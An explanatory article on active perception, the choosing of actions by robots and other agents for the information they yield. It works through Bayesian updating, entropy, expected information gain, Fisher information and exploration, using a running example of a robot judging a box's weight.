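# Active Perception and Choosing Actions for the Information They Yield

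## Agents that choose what they sense

Active perception means choosing actions for what they will let an agent sense. People do this routinely, as when they tilt a page towards the light or squeeze a pear before buying it. Researchers in robotics and computer vision took up the term in the 1980s. The subject draws on engineering, statistics, and the psychology of looking and touching. Its central problem is how an agent with a body can predict which action will give it the most information.

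A robot has to carry a closed cardboard box to a shelf, and it needs a different grip depending on whether the box is heavy or light. The first camera image is consistent with both. The robot can look more closely to see whether the card sags at the bottom, or walk round the box in case the far side shows more. It can also get its gripper under an edge and lift, which takes longer and may spill something but would nearly settle the question. Each action determines what the sensors register next, and the new reading changes what the robot takes to be likely, which changes what is worth doing next. This cycle is the perception-action loop. Active perception occurs when the robot chooses an action at least partly for the reading it will produce.

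In *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), an agent's next action depends on what it is uncertain about. It changes its viewpoint when its view is blocked or uninformative, probes physically when contents are hidden, and asks when it is unsure what a person wants.

Most machine vision systems label images from a camera that somebody else has pointed. Sminchisescu (2026), in *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception*, distinguishes between treating observation as given and treating it as a decision variable. The difference matters more for a robot than for a photo archive. Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos (2017), in *Revisiting active perception*, imagine a filter that recognises knives in images and is right 90% of the time. Someone searching a database with it gets nine good pictures in ten, but a robot that reaches for whatever the filter marks will grab the wrong thing one time in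 ten. They prefer to use the filter as a hint about where a knife might be and have the robot look there more carefully. If the robot still can't find the knife, it can change its position or move the bowl that hides it.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Active Visual Perception* that a better recogniser makes up for some of what a fixed image lacks but cannot fully replace evidence that nobody collected. They strictly distinguish collecting new evidence from reinterpreting a fixed image, which is all a model does however long it reasons over that image. To test how far such reasoning goes, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, gave multimodal language models, which take in images as well as text, 85 pictures with questions that no single glance can answer, such as tracing one rope through a tangle. In July 2026 the best model they tried, GPT-5.5,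 got 10.6% right, while three people averaged 96.1%. Coding agents built on such models, which could write and run their own image-processing programs, scored between 24.7% and 50.6%. The scores alone don't show why the models did so much worse than the people. The models may have failed because they encoded each picture once and could then only shift attention among the parts of that encoding, whereas the people could move their eyes over the picture. The encoding may equally have lost the necessary detail at the start.

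### From active touch to animate vision

James J. Gibson, a psychologist at Cornell University, did much to develop the idea early on. He was first interested in optic flow, the pattern of motion that sweeps across the retina as an observer moves. By choosing a path, the observer determines which features of the scene the flow will reveal. In 1962 he showed that people tell objects apart better by active touch than by passive touch. *Pre-Gibsonian observations on active touch* (2016) traces the concept through German-language research back to the early 19th century, although historians of psychology often begin with his work.

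A year later, in the unpublished manuscript *On Exploratory vs. Performatory Manipulation*, Gibson (1963) distinguished two uses of the hand by their purpose: "information in one case and achievement in the other". The same squeeze can serve either purpose. Engineers kept this distinction but not Gibson's later opposition to any account of perception as information processing, because their own work was information processing.

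Tenenbaum's Stanford thesis, *Accommodation in Computer Vision* (1970), described a television camera whose settings a computer adjusted as part of recognising a scene. The computer was to guide a mechanical arm among toy blocks, and each brightness sample it received could take only 16 values. When those values covered the full range from dark to bright, the faint edge between two faces of a cube was lost. Fitting them into a narrower range brought out that edge but lost others. Tenenbaum concluded that no single image would serve every perceptual goal. To find a red cube against a black background, he put a red filter in front of the lens and cut off everything below average brightness. Cubes of other colours then blended into the background, and the computer only had to look for the largest jump from black to white. The right settings depended on what the system already knew about the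 scene. Against a white background, for example, the same search would have needed a green filter to make the red cube dark.

Barrow and Popplestone suggested in 1971 that a machine might walk round an object or prod it, but they offered no method. Bajcsy set out a programme in 1988, defining active sensing as a problem of "intelligent control strategies applied to the data acquisition process" (quoted in Bajcsy and colleagues). These strategies depend on how the system currently interprets its data. *Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics* (Bajcsy, 1989) distinguishes this meaning of "active" from the one engineers applied to radar and sonar, which send out energy. Bajcsy meant the purposeful use of an ordinary sensor, which may only receive. She also denied that this was plain control theory, because the feedback consists of processed data (extracted features and the relations among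 them) and the system never has a complete description of its own state. She argued that a robot cannot learn some facts by looking, such as whether two touching objects can be separated, unless a gap already shows or the robot knows a great deal about the objects beforehand. Similarly, looking at a closed box does not reveal its weight.

Also in 1988, Aloimonos and two co-authors called an observer active when it controls the geometry of its own sensors to see better. They argued mathematically that recovering a solid shape from the shading in one image is an ill-posed problem, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer, but that an observer that controls its own movement gains the extra constraints needed to determine one. Ballard's *Animate vision* (1991) added an argument about efficiency. A camera that can turn its gaze needs high resolution only where it is pointing, so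 it can work with very coarse images and still behave as if it saw everything sharply.

Not everyone thought that this amounted to a new theory. Fermüller and Aloimonos later complained that most studies in active vision still aimed to reconstruct the whole scene, and used movement only to make the old equations solvable. The complaint has merit, because a camera can be moved to improve a complete three-dimensional model without anyone first deciding what information the system needs.

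### The five questions

Bajcsy and colleagues correct that omission. They define an active perceiver as an agent that knows why it wants to sense, then chooses what to perceive and decides how, when and where to do so.

The "why" is that the robot suspects the box is heavy, and its grip depends on whether it is. The "what" is the bottom edge of the box, where the weight should show. The "how" includes positioning the body, setting focus and light, and preparing the recognition software to detect sagging card. The "when" is the period in which an expectation holds. For example, the box may flex only while the gripper is pulling at it. The "where" is the viewpoint from which the robot observes the box.

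Four of these questions exclude almost nothing. The paper that proposes the definition acknowledges that virtually every intelligent agent ever built satisfies at least one item on the list. A doorbell camera, for example, has a "where". The restrictive part is "why", together with the words "and then" that follow it in the original. A machine "knows" why it senses only in a loose sense, but its present state must give rise to an expectation, and the expectation must select an action that would test it. A fixed, pre-specified control loop does not qualify. An agent that has a "why" and determines at least one of the other four is an active perceiver, and one that handles all five is a complete one.

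The rule excludes a thermostat. A thermostat senses and acts, and its action changes its next reading, so it has a kind of loop. But it turns on the boiler only to warm the room, never to get information about the temperature. In Gibson's terms, all its actions are performatory.

A camera that sweeps a fixed path is a harder case, because its movement does bring new views. Li and colleagues still don't count this as active perception, since producing different images is not enough. The same path would count if the system had chosen it to expose a hidden region. Two cameras could therefore record identical films with only one perceiving actively, if its system chose the path for that purpose and the other camera followed a path set by its installer.

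Someone looking for lost keys easily passes this test. She remembers coming in from the rain, expects the keys to be in her coat, and feels the pockets. They are empty, so she tries the hall table. Each search tests an expectation, and the result changes what she expects next.

The two definitions differ on actions with more than one purpose. Li and colleagues require only that the expected evidence be part of the reason for an action, so their definition includes a robot that takes a slightly longer route to the shelf because that route offers a better view of the box. Bajcsy and colleagues make sensing the primary purpose. The looser definition suits real robots better because they can seldom move for information alone.

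### Preplanned, open-loop and closed-loop sensing

If the same recorded movements can have different causes, watching an agent once cannot show whether it is perceiving actively. An experimenter has to change the task, or what the agent has already seen, and check whether its next movement changes too. *Theoretical perspectives on active sensing* (Yang, Wolpert and Lengyel, 2016) classifies strategies by this dependence. It divides the agent into an observer, which turns sensory input into beliefs, and a planner, which picks the next movement. Removing links between the task, observer and planner gives four strategies.

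| Strategy | What the planner uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preplanned, task-independent | A general pattern, whatever the task | Gaze that follows a Lévy flight, a random walk of many short steps and a few long ones, which resembles human eye movements in its statistics |
| Preplanned, task-dependent | The task alone | A ship that hunts a submerged submarine along a logarithmic spiral |
| Active open-loop | The task and the first observation | A viewer who glances at a face, picks the regions worth inspecting, and goes through them in the planned order |
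| Active closed-loop | The task and every observation so far | A viewer who judges the time of day in a painting and chooses each new place to look from what the last one showed |

Yang and colleagues use Rembrandt's *The Night Watch* as an example. A first look at a brightly lit patch suggests morning. The planner then compares the places it could look next by how much each should reduce uncertainty about the time of day. It directs the eyes to the sky, which changes the conclusion to night. An open-loop viewer might also have looked at the sky, but only if the sky was already on its list of places to look after the first glance.

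Open-loop sensing only partly satisfies the ban on pre-specified loops. The agent uses its own first observation to plan how to answer a real question, but nothing it sees afterwards can change the plan. The sensing therefore seems active at the start and mechanical after that.

A closed loop is not always better than a fixed plan. The spiral is provably the best search for the submarine, and it can be planned in port. A plan can do this well because, until the ship finds the submarine, the captain can predict every observation: the submarine is not here. Updating helps when the agent can't predict what it will observe. It also takes computation, which is one reason for an agent to settle for a plan. A preplanned strategy can still respond to what the agent sees, since a bright or moving spot may draw the eyes without any belief about the task. Human gaze appears to mix the strategies, with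 both the conspicuousness of a feature and its usefulness influencing the next eye movement.

### Belief and uncertainty in numbers

A closed loop needs a record of what the agent thinks so far. This record, called the belief, is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to possible states of the world or to possible models of it. Before a second look, the robot might assign "heavy" and "light" a probability of 0.5 each.

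Bayes' rule tells it how to revise them. Multiply the old probability of each possibility by the probability of the observation if that possibility were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the robot looks again and sees the card sagging. Suppose too that 60% of heavy boxes sag and 20% of light ones do. Then

$$P(\text{heavy}\mid\text{sag})=\frac{0.6\times0.5}{0.6\times0.5+0.2\times0.5}=\frac{0.3}{0.4}=0.75.$$

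The 60% and the 20% come from the robot's model of boxes and cameras. If that model is wrong, the belief calculated from these numbers will be wrong too.

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. For a belief $p$ over possibilities $x$ it is

$$H(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

in bits. An even split between two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The belief of 0.75 and 0.25 comes to about 0.81 bits, so the sagging card has removed roughly 0.19 bits of doubt. That is a small return. A shift from 50% to 75% feels like progress, but it leaves most of the original uncertainty standing. The figure also depends on the choice of unknown: the second look may have taught the robot a good deal about the colour of the box, and none of that counts towards its weight.

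KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one belief lies from another. From an old belief $p$ to a new belief $q$ it is

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log_2\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

For the sagging card this gives $0.75\log_2(0.75/0.5)+0.25\log_2(0.25/0.5)$, again about 0.19 bits. This equals the fall in entropy because the old belief was an even split. Suppose the robot then walks round the box and finds the far side perfectly flat, which it expects of 30% of heavy boxes and 90% of light ones. By Bayes' rule, its belief returns to 0.5 and 0.5. Its entropy has risen by 0.19 bits, so by that measure the walk left it worse off. The KL divergence of the new belief from the old is about 0.21 bits, which is positive because the robot did learn that its confidence had been premature. KL divergence is never negative, and it is not symmetrical, which is why the change from 0.5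 to 0.75 gave 0.19 bits but the change back gave 0.21.

Lifting the box would probably bring the entropy close to zero. But the robot has to compare lifting with looking before it has either reading, so it must average the reduction in entropy over the readings each action might produce. This average is the action's expected information gain.

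## Expected information gain and how to calculate it

Let $X$ be the unknown in question, $a$ an action and $o$ an observation that the action might produce. The expected information gain of the action is then

$$\mathrm{EIG}(a)=H(X)-\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,H(X\mid o,a).$$

The first term is the entropy of the agent's current belief. To calculate the second, the agent works out the belief it would hold after each possible observation, then averages the entropies of those beliefs, weighting each by the probability of its observation.

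The robot that saw the card sag could have done this calculation before it looked. With its belief evenly split, it expected a sag with probability 0.4. A sag would leave 0.81 bits of entropy, and a straight edge would leave 0.92. The weighted average is about 0.88 bits, so the expected information gain from looking was about 0.12 bits. The sag it then saw removed 0.19 bits, more than the expected gain.

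The British statistician Dennis Lindley introduced expected information gain in 1956, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. He meant it for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", so it takes no account of whether the knowledge is useful. The physicist David MacKay brought it to machine learning in 1992, to choose which measurements a learning system should take next. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* derives three criteria, each for a different choice of what to gain information about.

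The choice of unknown can change which action is best. In *Optimal experimental design*, Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) consider an experimenter with one sensor to place in a square, where a substance spreads from a hidden source and drifts. If the unknown is the source's position, the best places for the sensor are about a fifth of the square's width from the square's centre. If the unknown is the later concentration at a particular spot, the best place is quite different and changes with the spot.

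### Two forms of the same quantity

There is a second way to calculate the gain. The total uncertainty about $X$ and $o$ together equals the uncertainty about $X$ plus whatever uncertainty about $o$ would remain if the agent knew $X$. It also equals the uncertainty about $o$ plus whatever would remain about $X$ if the agent knew $o$. Writing $\bar H$ for an average entropy,

$$H(X)+\bar H(o\mid X,a)=H(o\mid a)+\bar H(X\mid o,a).$$

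Moving one term to each side gives

$$\mathrm{EIG}(a)=H(X)-\bar H(X\mid o,a)=H(o\mid a)-\bar H(o\mid X,a).$$

The right-hand form is the agent's uncertainty about what it will observe, minus the uncertainty it would still have about the observation if it knew the answer to its question. Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between $X$ and $o$ because it is the same in both directions. The derivation assumes that the action does not change $X$. Lifting a box does not change its weight, but shaking a box to find out whether the glass inside is intact may break the glass. In that case, $X$ has to stand for the state of the glass before the shake.

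Suppose the box is equally likely to be heavy or light, so the robot's belief has an entropy of 1 bit. Lifting the box gives a reading that is right 90% of the time, whichever is true. It has grown darker, so a second look would be right only 60% of the time. After a lift, the robot would assign probability 0.9 to whichever answer the reading gave, leaving an entropy of 0.469 bits. The lift's expected information gain is therefore $1-0.469=0.531$ bits. The look would leave probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with an entropy of 0.971 bits, so its expected gain is 0.029 bits, about one-eighteenth of the lift's.

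The second form uses how well the robot can predict the reading. Before the lift, both readings are equally likely, so the reading has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing that the box was heavy would still leave 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the reading, because the sensor sometimes makes errors. The difference is again 0.531 bits.

The two calculations contain the same numbers only because the example is symmetrical. For the earlier look at the sagging card, the first form is 1 minus 0.875. In the second form, the observation has an entropy of 0.971 bits. That entropy would still be 0.971 bits if we knew the box was heavy, but 0.722 if we knew it was light, for an average of 0.846. Both forms give 0.125 bits.

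The second form can take much less computation. As Yang and colleagues point out, the first requires the agent to update its belief for every observation it might make, although it will make only one of them. In the second form, the agent predicts observations from the belief it already has. This saves hardly any arithmetic with two possible weights, but it matters when each update is a long calculation, such as refitting a three-dimensional map of a room. To use the first form, a robot comparing 50 camera positions with 100 possible readings at each would have to refit the map 5,000 times.

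### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Suppose the room also has a lamp in the corner that shows one of eight patterns, chosen at random and unrelated to the box. The robot could watch the lamp instead of examining the box.

| Action | Entropy of the observation (bits) | Entropy left if the weight were known (bits) | Expected information gain about the weight (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the box | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
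| Take a second look | 1 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| Watch the lamp | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Eight equally likely patterns have an entropy of 3 bits, so the lamp is the hardest of the three to predict. Knowing the weight of the box would not make the lamp's pattern easier to predict, so the expected information gain is zero. The first form also gives zero, since the belief about the box is the same after every pattern.

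The third column holds irreducible uncertainty, the randomness that would remain in the observation even if the robot knew the weight. The last column holds reducible uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty about the observation that comes from not knowing the weight. Many authors call the first aleatoric and the second epistemic. A robot that ranked its actions by the entropy of the observation would watch the lamp, and it would rank the lift and the look equally.

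Ranking actions by observation entropy is safe in the common case where every action has the same amount of noise and the noise is independent of the unknown. The subtracted term is then the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Huan and colleagues call this method by its usual name, maximum entropy sampling. It suits choosing where to place a thermometer that is equally accurate in every position. It would be a poor guide for a robot whose cameras, fingers and microphones differ in reliability.

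The 0.469 bits in the lift's row measure uncertainty about the reading. Because of the symmetry, the robot's uncertainty about the weight after one lift is also 0.469 bits, but if the sensor's errors are independent, a second lift should remove another 0.211 bits of it on average.

Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on the question. A robot that did not know whether the lamp was random or repeated a fixed sequence would have a reason to watch it, because it could find out by watching. After enough patterns it would know, and the gain from further watching would fall towards zero.

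An agent can calculate expected information gain before an observation, but it can measure surprise only afterwards. One common definition of the surprise of an observation is $-\log_2 P(o)$, which is large for anything improbable. By this definition, every lamp pattern has a surprise of 3 bits, however many the agent has already seen. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, instead define surprise as the KL divergence of the new belief from the old. Suppose a moth flies out of the box as the robot lifts it. This is very improbable, but if it is just as improbable for a heavy box as for a light one, the Bayesian surprise about the weight is zero. Itti and Baldi make a similar point about a stream of randomly coloured pixels, which keeps activating simple feature detectors long after it has stopped causing Bayesian surprise in an observer.

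Expected information gain is the average Bayesian surprise over the observations an action might produce, so an agent can use it to predict how far its belief will move. Itti and Baldi's experiment tested only surprise, which is calculated after an observation. They recorded the eye movements of eight people watching 50 video clips, and found that 72% of gaze shifts landed on places their program rated as more surprising than average. The program calculated each rating at the start of the gaze shift, using simple models of small image patches. Surprise predicted the targets nearly 20% better than the next best measure and 60% better than local entropy, the best of the measures that ignored motion. The result shows that people look towards places where the picture has just changed unexpectedly, but doesn't show whether they predict what they will learn by looking there.

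### Observations that raise uncertainty

Walking round the box left the robot less certain, but it was still a good choice. The robot found a flat side, which had a probability of 0.45 and left its belief in "heavy" at 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. A bulging side had a probability of 0.55 and would have raised that belief to about 0.95, leaving 0.27 bits. The expected entropy after the walk was therefore 0.597 bits, compared with 0.811 before it, so the expected gain was about 0.21 bits.

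No action can have a negative expected gain, because the agent's possible future beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average to its current belief. In this example, $0.45\times0.5+0.55\times0.955=0.75$. The entropy of an average of beliefs is at least the average of their entropies, so the current belief is at least as uncertain as the future beliefs are on average. The gain is zero only when the observation is independent of the unknown, as the lamp is independent of the box.

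Expected information gain can be positive even when most of the possible observations would not reduce the agent's uncertainty. A problem sheet titled *Exercise* reproduces a table of MacKay's in which an unknown with four possible values has an entropy of 1.75 bits, and an agent makes one of four equally likely observations. Two of the observations leave the entropy at 1.75 bits, a third raises it to 2 bits, and the fourth reduces it to zero, so the expected gain is 0.375 bits. One of the two observations that leave the entropy unchanged still makes a different value the most likely one, and the KL divergence for that change is 0.25 bits.

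### When the prior or the sensor model is wrong

An agent calculates all of these figures from its own model, and the rule that expected information gain is never negative holds only if that model is right. The effect of a wrong model can be measured by scoring the robot on the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth. With an even belief, it scores $\log_2 0.5=-1$. After a lift, it gives the truth a probability of 0.9 if the reading is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. If the sensor is right 90% of the time, as the robot's model assumes, the average score is $-0.469$. The average improvement is then 0.531 bits, which equals the expected information gain. In 1979 the statistician José Bernardo used this kind of scoring to justify Lindley's measure in terms of decision theory.

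Now suppose that the sensor is worn and is right only 60% of the time, but the robot still assumes 90%. It calculates a gain of 0.531 bits, lifts the box, and watches its entropy fall by just that amount. Its average score is now

$$0.6\log_2 0.9+0.4\log_2 0.1\approx-1.42,$$

which is 0.42 bits worse than if it had never touched the box. It has become more certain and less accurate, and nothing in its own figures reveals this. The same thing can happen when a sensor keeps repeating a single error. The robot credits a second lift with another 0.211 bits, because it assumes that the errors are independent, but the second reading is just a copy of the first.

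A wrong prior can make a good action look worthless. If half the boxes in a warehouse are heavy but the robot starts out 99% sure that each one is light, it calculates an expected information gain of 0.025 bits from a lift. It will probably skip the lift and miss the readings that would have corrected its prior.

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, explain why the measure is so fragile. The sensor model enters the calculation twice, because it determines both the probability the agent gives to each observation and the belief the agent would hold after it. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) deals with two common faults: outliers in the data, such as readings spoiled by a slipping gripper, and a wrong assumption about the noise distribution. A worse fault is a missing hypothesis. If the box is glued to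 the floor and the robot has no hypothesis for that, it will conclude with great confidence that the box is heavy. MacKay acknowledged that all three of his criteria assume the right answer is among the hypotheses, and wrote that this "may prove to be their main weakness".

Abdulsamad and colleagues treat the choice of experiment as a game against an adversary. The experimenter chooses a way of selecting experiments, and the adversary then picks the data-generating process, within a fixed KL divergence of the experimenter's model, that makes those experiments least informative. The experimenter's best strategy changes the belief update as well as the score. Before applying Bayes' rule, the experimenter raises the probability of the observation under each hypothesis to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which weakens the evidence.

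In the box example, $\alpha=0.5$ means that a reading of "heavy" moves the belief to 0.75 instead of 0.9. If the sensor really is right 90% of the time, this reduces the average improvement from 0.53 bits to 0.43. If it is right only 60% of the time, the average loss shrinks from 0.42 bits to 0.05. The reduction in loss is larger than the reduction in improvement, but the robot has to set $\alpha$ before it has evidence of how bad its model is. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, every action's score does too, until the measure can no longer be used to rank actions.

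### Continuous unknowns and nested sampling

A robot that has to set its grip force needs the object's weight in kilograms. Weight is then a continuous quantity, so the sums become integrals over all possible weights and readings. The entropy of a continuous belief can be negative and depends on the units. The expected gain is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the units because changing from kilograms to grams shifts the entropy before and after the reading by the same amount.

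The integrals have a simple solution if the belief follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and the sensor adds Gaussian noise to the true value. With a standard deviation of $\sigma_X$ for the belief and $\sigma_o$ for the noise,

$$\mathrm{EIG}=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_o^2}\right).$$

If the robot's belief about the weight has a standard deviation of 2 kg and its sensor noise has one of 0.5 kg, the expected information gain from a lift is $\tfrac12\log_2 17$, or about 2.04 bits. In this special case, the entropy after the lift does not depend on the reading, so the calculation does not require averaging over possible readings.

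Most sensors are less convenient, and the agent has to estimate the gain by simulation. The standard method is nested Monte Carlo sampling, which uses the second form:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log_2 p(o_i\mid x_i,a)-\log_2\!\left(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}p(o_i\mid x_{ij},a)\right)\right].$$

The robot draws a weight $x_i$ from its belief, simulates a reading $o_i$ for it, and calculates how probable that reading was given $x_i$. It then draws $M$ more weights, calculates how probable the same reading would have been for each, and averages these probabilities to estimate how probable the reading was overall. A reading is informative if it was much more probable given $x_i$ than overall. The robot repeats this $N$ times and averages the results, then starts again for the next action.

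With too few inner samples, the estimate comes out too high. For the lift with its two possible weights, a single inner sample gives 1.27 bits on average, which is more than the robot's entire uncertainty. With 100 inner samples, the excess is only about 0.005 bits. This happens because the formula takes the logarithm of a noisy average, and a logarithm falls further when its argument is too low than it rises when the argument is too high by the same amount. Using one inner sample adds 0.74 bits to the estimate for the lift but only 0.03 to the estimate for the look, so a robot that uses few samples will tend to overrate its most precise sensors the most.

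The method also takes a lot of computation. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (2018) gives the sample sizes needed for a chosen accuracy. To halve the error, the agent has to quadruple $N$ and double $M$, which takes eight times as much computation, whereas ordinary sampling takes only four times as much. According to Huan and colleagues, a multilevel estimator, which combines many rough estimates with a few careful ones, reduces that factor to four. They also describe importance sampling, in which the agent draws the inner samples mainly from values that would explain the simulated reading. This reduces the error but doesn't change how fast it falls as samples increase.

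Very precise sensors cause a further problem. If a sensor is accurate to a gram and the belief covers several kilograms, there may be no inner sample that could have produced the simulated reading. The inner average is then close to zero, and the estimated gain can be infinite. *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems* (2011) avoids this by using the same samples for both loops, so the inner average always includes the weight that generated the reading. However, sharing $N$ samples limits the estimate to at most $\log_2 N$ bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 samples.

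An agent can also reduce the computation its simulations need. *A Multi-fidelity Estimator of the Expected Information Gain* (2025) combines an accurate model with faster approximations. Using only an approximation is faster still, but the estimate then converges to the gain that would be correct if the approximation were true. More samples won't correct this error, and neither will a neural network trained to estimate the gain from the same simulations.

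### Fisher information

Robotics researchers often avoid simulated readings by using Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the possible readings respond to a small change in the unknown:

$$F(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{o\mid x,a}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\ln p(o\mid x,a)\right)^{2}\right].$$

For a sensor with Gaussian noise, the Fisher information $F$ is $1/\sigma_o^2$. Substituting it into the formula for the lift gives $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\sigma_X^2F)$, which is again 2.04 bits, so the formula is exact in the Gaussian case. *Active Perception for 3D Scene Representations in Robotics* (Jiang, 2025) uses Fisher information to score camera positions without needing the images that the camera would take there.

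Outside that case, $F$ varies with $x$, which the agent doesn't know. The simplest solution is to calculate $F$ at the agent's best guess. Huan and colleagues call this relatively crude, because it ignores the rest of the belief. For example, suppose a robot can lift a box to weigh it, but its force sensor cannot read above 5 kg and its best guess of the weight is 8 kg. A slightly heavier or lighter box would give the same maximum reading, so the Fisher information is zero and the lift looks useless. But if the robot thinks 2 kg is almost as likely as 8 kg, lifting the box would tell the two apart and remove nearly 1 bit of uncertainty.

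The approximation can also overestimate the information gained. A camera above a plain square lid can detect a very small turn, because the edges move, so the Fisher information about the lid's angle is high. But the lid looks the same after every quarter turn. If all angles were equally likely at the start, the image leaves four equally likely angles, or 2 bits of uncertainty that the Fisher information does not reflect. Averaging the Fisher information over the whole belief, as many designers do, would partly correct the force sensor's score but not the camera's. Fisher information measures how finely a sensor separates neighbouring values, while active perception often requires distinguishing values that are far apart.

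With several unknowns, Fisher information becomes a matrix, and the agent has to reduce it to one number. Adding up the diagonal entries (the trace) is quick but can be misleading. Suppose one action gives information of 100 about a box's weight and none about its friction, while another gives 40 about each. The first action has the higher trace, 100 to 80. But if both beliefs start as independent Gaussians with a variance of 1, the information gain is about 3.3 bits for the first action and 5.4 for the second.

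Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, found this unevenness in the physical parameters of 26 robots, where a few parameters often held most of the information. They also warn that leaving out the other parameters distorts the calculation, because those parameters still affect what the robot senses. Their method estimates the parameters, keeps the ones the data can determine, and corrects for the influence of the rest. In navigation and manipulation tasks, the selection step improved performance by 35% and the correction by 22%. The method still uses the slope at the current estimate, so it cannot recover information about alternatives far from that estimate.

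## Planning to learn when a body limits what can be observed next

An agent may know which observation would be most informative but be in the wrong place to make it. A robot in the kitchen can't find out what is behind the bedroom door without walking there, and it may learn nothing on the way. A greedy agent, which picks the action with the best immediate gain, doesn't take this into account. How much worse it does as a result depends on how its world is laid out and what it is trying to find out.

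### State uncertainty and model uncertainty

A robot that can't tell whether a box is heavy or light has state uncertainty, which means it does not know how things are now. Even if it knows the box is heavy, it may not know whether a push will make the box slide or tip over. This is model uncertainty, or uncertainty about how the world works. If somebody swaps the box, the robot's knowledge of the weight becomes useless, but what it learned about pushing may carry over to the new box.

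The formula for expected information gain serves for both, because $X$ can stand for any unknown. For state uncertainty, $X$ is the weight. For model uncertainty, $X$ is the probability $\theta$ that a push makes the box slide, and the gain from a push is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\text{push})=H(o)-\bar H(o\mid\theta).$$

To get the last term, the robot averages over its belief about $\theta$.

Real robots usually face both kinds of uncertainty at once. If a robot pushes a box and it stays put, the box may be heavier than expected or the floor may be rougher. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the standard treatment, which makes the unknown rules of the world another hidden variable with a prior. The agent then plans over its possible future beliefs, and the best such plan is optimal by definition. That plan is hard to find because there are so many possible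 beliefs. *Searching for a source without gradients* (Loisy and Eloy, 2021) considers a searcher on a ten-by-ten grid, with four moves and three possible observations at each step. Within 100 steps, it could reach more distinct beliefs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Missing information and predicted information gain

Little and Sommer (2011), in *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, made the problem manageable by assuming that the agent always knows its state. The agent moves among a small number of states, such as the rooms of a maze, but does not know where its actions lead. Because the outcomes are partly random, it has to learn the probability that each action in each room will take it to every other room. It has no reward and no other task, and it can only try actions from the room it is in.

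Let $\theta_{as}(s')$ be the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and let $\hat\theta_{as}(s')$ be the agent's estimate. The table of estimates is a very simple world model. Little and Sommer measure its total error by the missing information,

$$I_M=\sum_{a,s}D(\theta_{as}\,\|\,\hat\theta_{as}),$$

which adds up the KL divergences for all combinations of action and state. It is zero when the whole table is right. Every entry counts equally, whether or not the agent will ever need it.

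The agent holds a belief about each set of probabilities and uses the average of that belief as its estimate. Little and Sommer prove that no other estimate has lower expected missing information. If the agent initially considers all possible sets of probabilities equally likely, it calculates the estimate by counting how often the action has led to each state, adding 1 to every count, and dividing each result by the new total.

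An experimenter who knows the true probabilities can calculate the missing information, but the agent can't. It can, however, predict how far an action should reduce it. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s^*$. Only the estimates for that action in that state change, from $\hat\theta$ to an updated version $\hat\theta^{*}$. The missing information falls by

$$D(\theta\,\|\,\hat\theta)-D(\theta\,\|\,\hat\theta^{*})=\sum_{s'}\theta(s')\log_2\frac{\hat\theta^{*}(s')}{\hat\theta(s')},$$

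because the terms that contain only $\theta$ cancel. The agent knows neither $\theta$ nor, before acting, $s^*$, so it averages over both. Take $\theta$ first. Given the earlier data and the new arrival in $s^*$, the average of $\theta(s')$ is by definition the updated estimate $\hat\theta^{*}(s')$. Substituting this turns the sum into $D(\hat\theta^{*}\,\|\,\hat\theta)$. The agent then averages over the states it might arrive in, using its current estimates as the weights:

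$$\mathrm{PIG}(a,s)=\sum_{s^*}\hat\theta_{as}(s^*)\,D(\hat\theta^{*}_{as}\,\|\,\hat\theta_{as}).$$

Little and Sommer call this the predicted information gain. It equals the expected fall in missing information, and the agent can calculate it from its own records. The order of the two models matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. The updated model comes first in the algebra and in the published paper, *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops* (Little and Sommer, 2013), but the 2011 manuscript reverses the order in the theorem.

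Consider again the robot that does not know whether a push will make the box slide or tip. Suppose that at first it regards every probability of sliding between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so its estimate is 1/2. A slide would raise the estimate to 2/3 and a tip would lower it to 1/3. In either case the KL divergence is

$$\tfrac23\log_2\frac{2/3}{1/2}+\tfrac13\log_2\frac{1/3}{1/2}\approx0.082,$$

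so the predicted information gain is 0.082 bits. After five slides and five tips, the estimate is 1/2 again. One more push would shift it only to 7/13 or 6/13, and the predicted gain is about 0.004 bits.

| Pushes so far | Entropy of the next outcome (bits) | Expected information gain about $\theta$ (bits) | Predicted information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.279 | 0.082 |
| Five slides and five tips | 1 | 0.058 | 0.004 |

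The entropy of the outcome stays at 1 bit throughout, so an agent that seeks unpredictable outcomes would have as much reason to make the eleventh push as the first.

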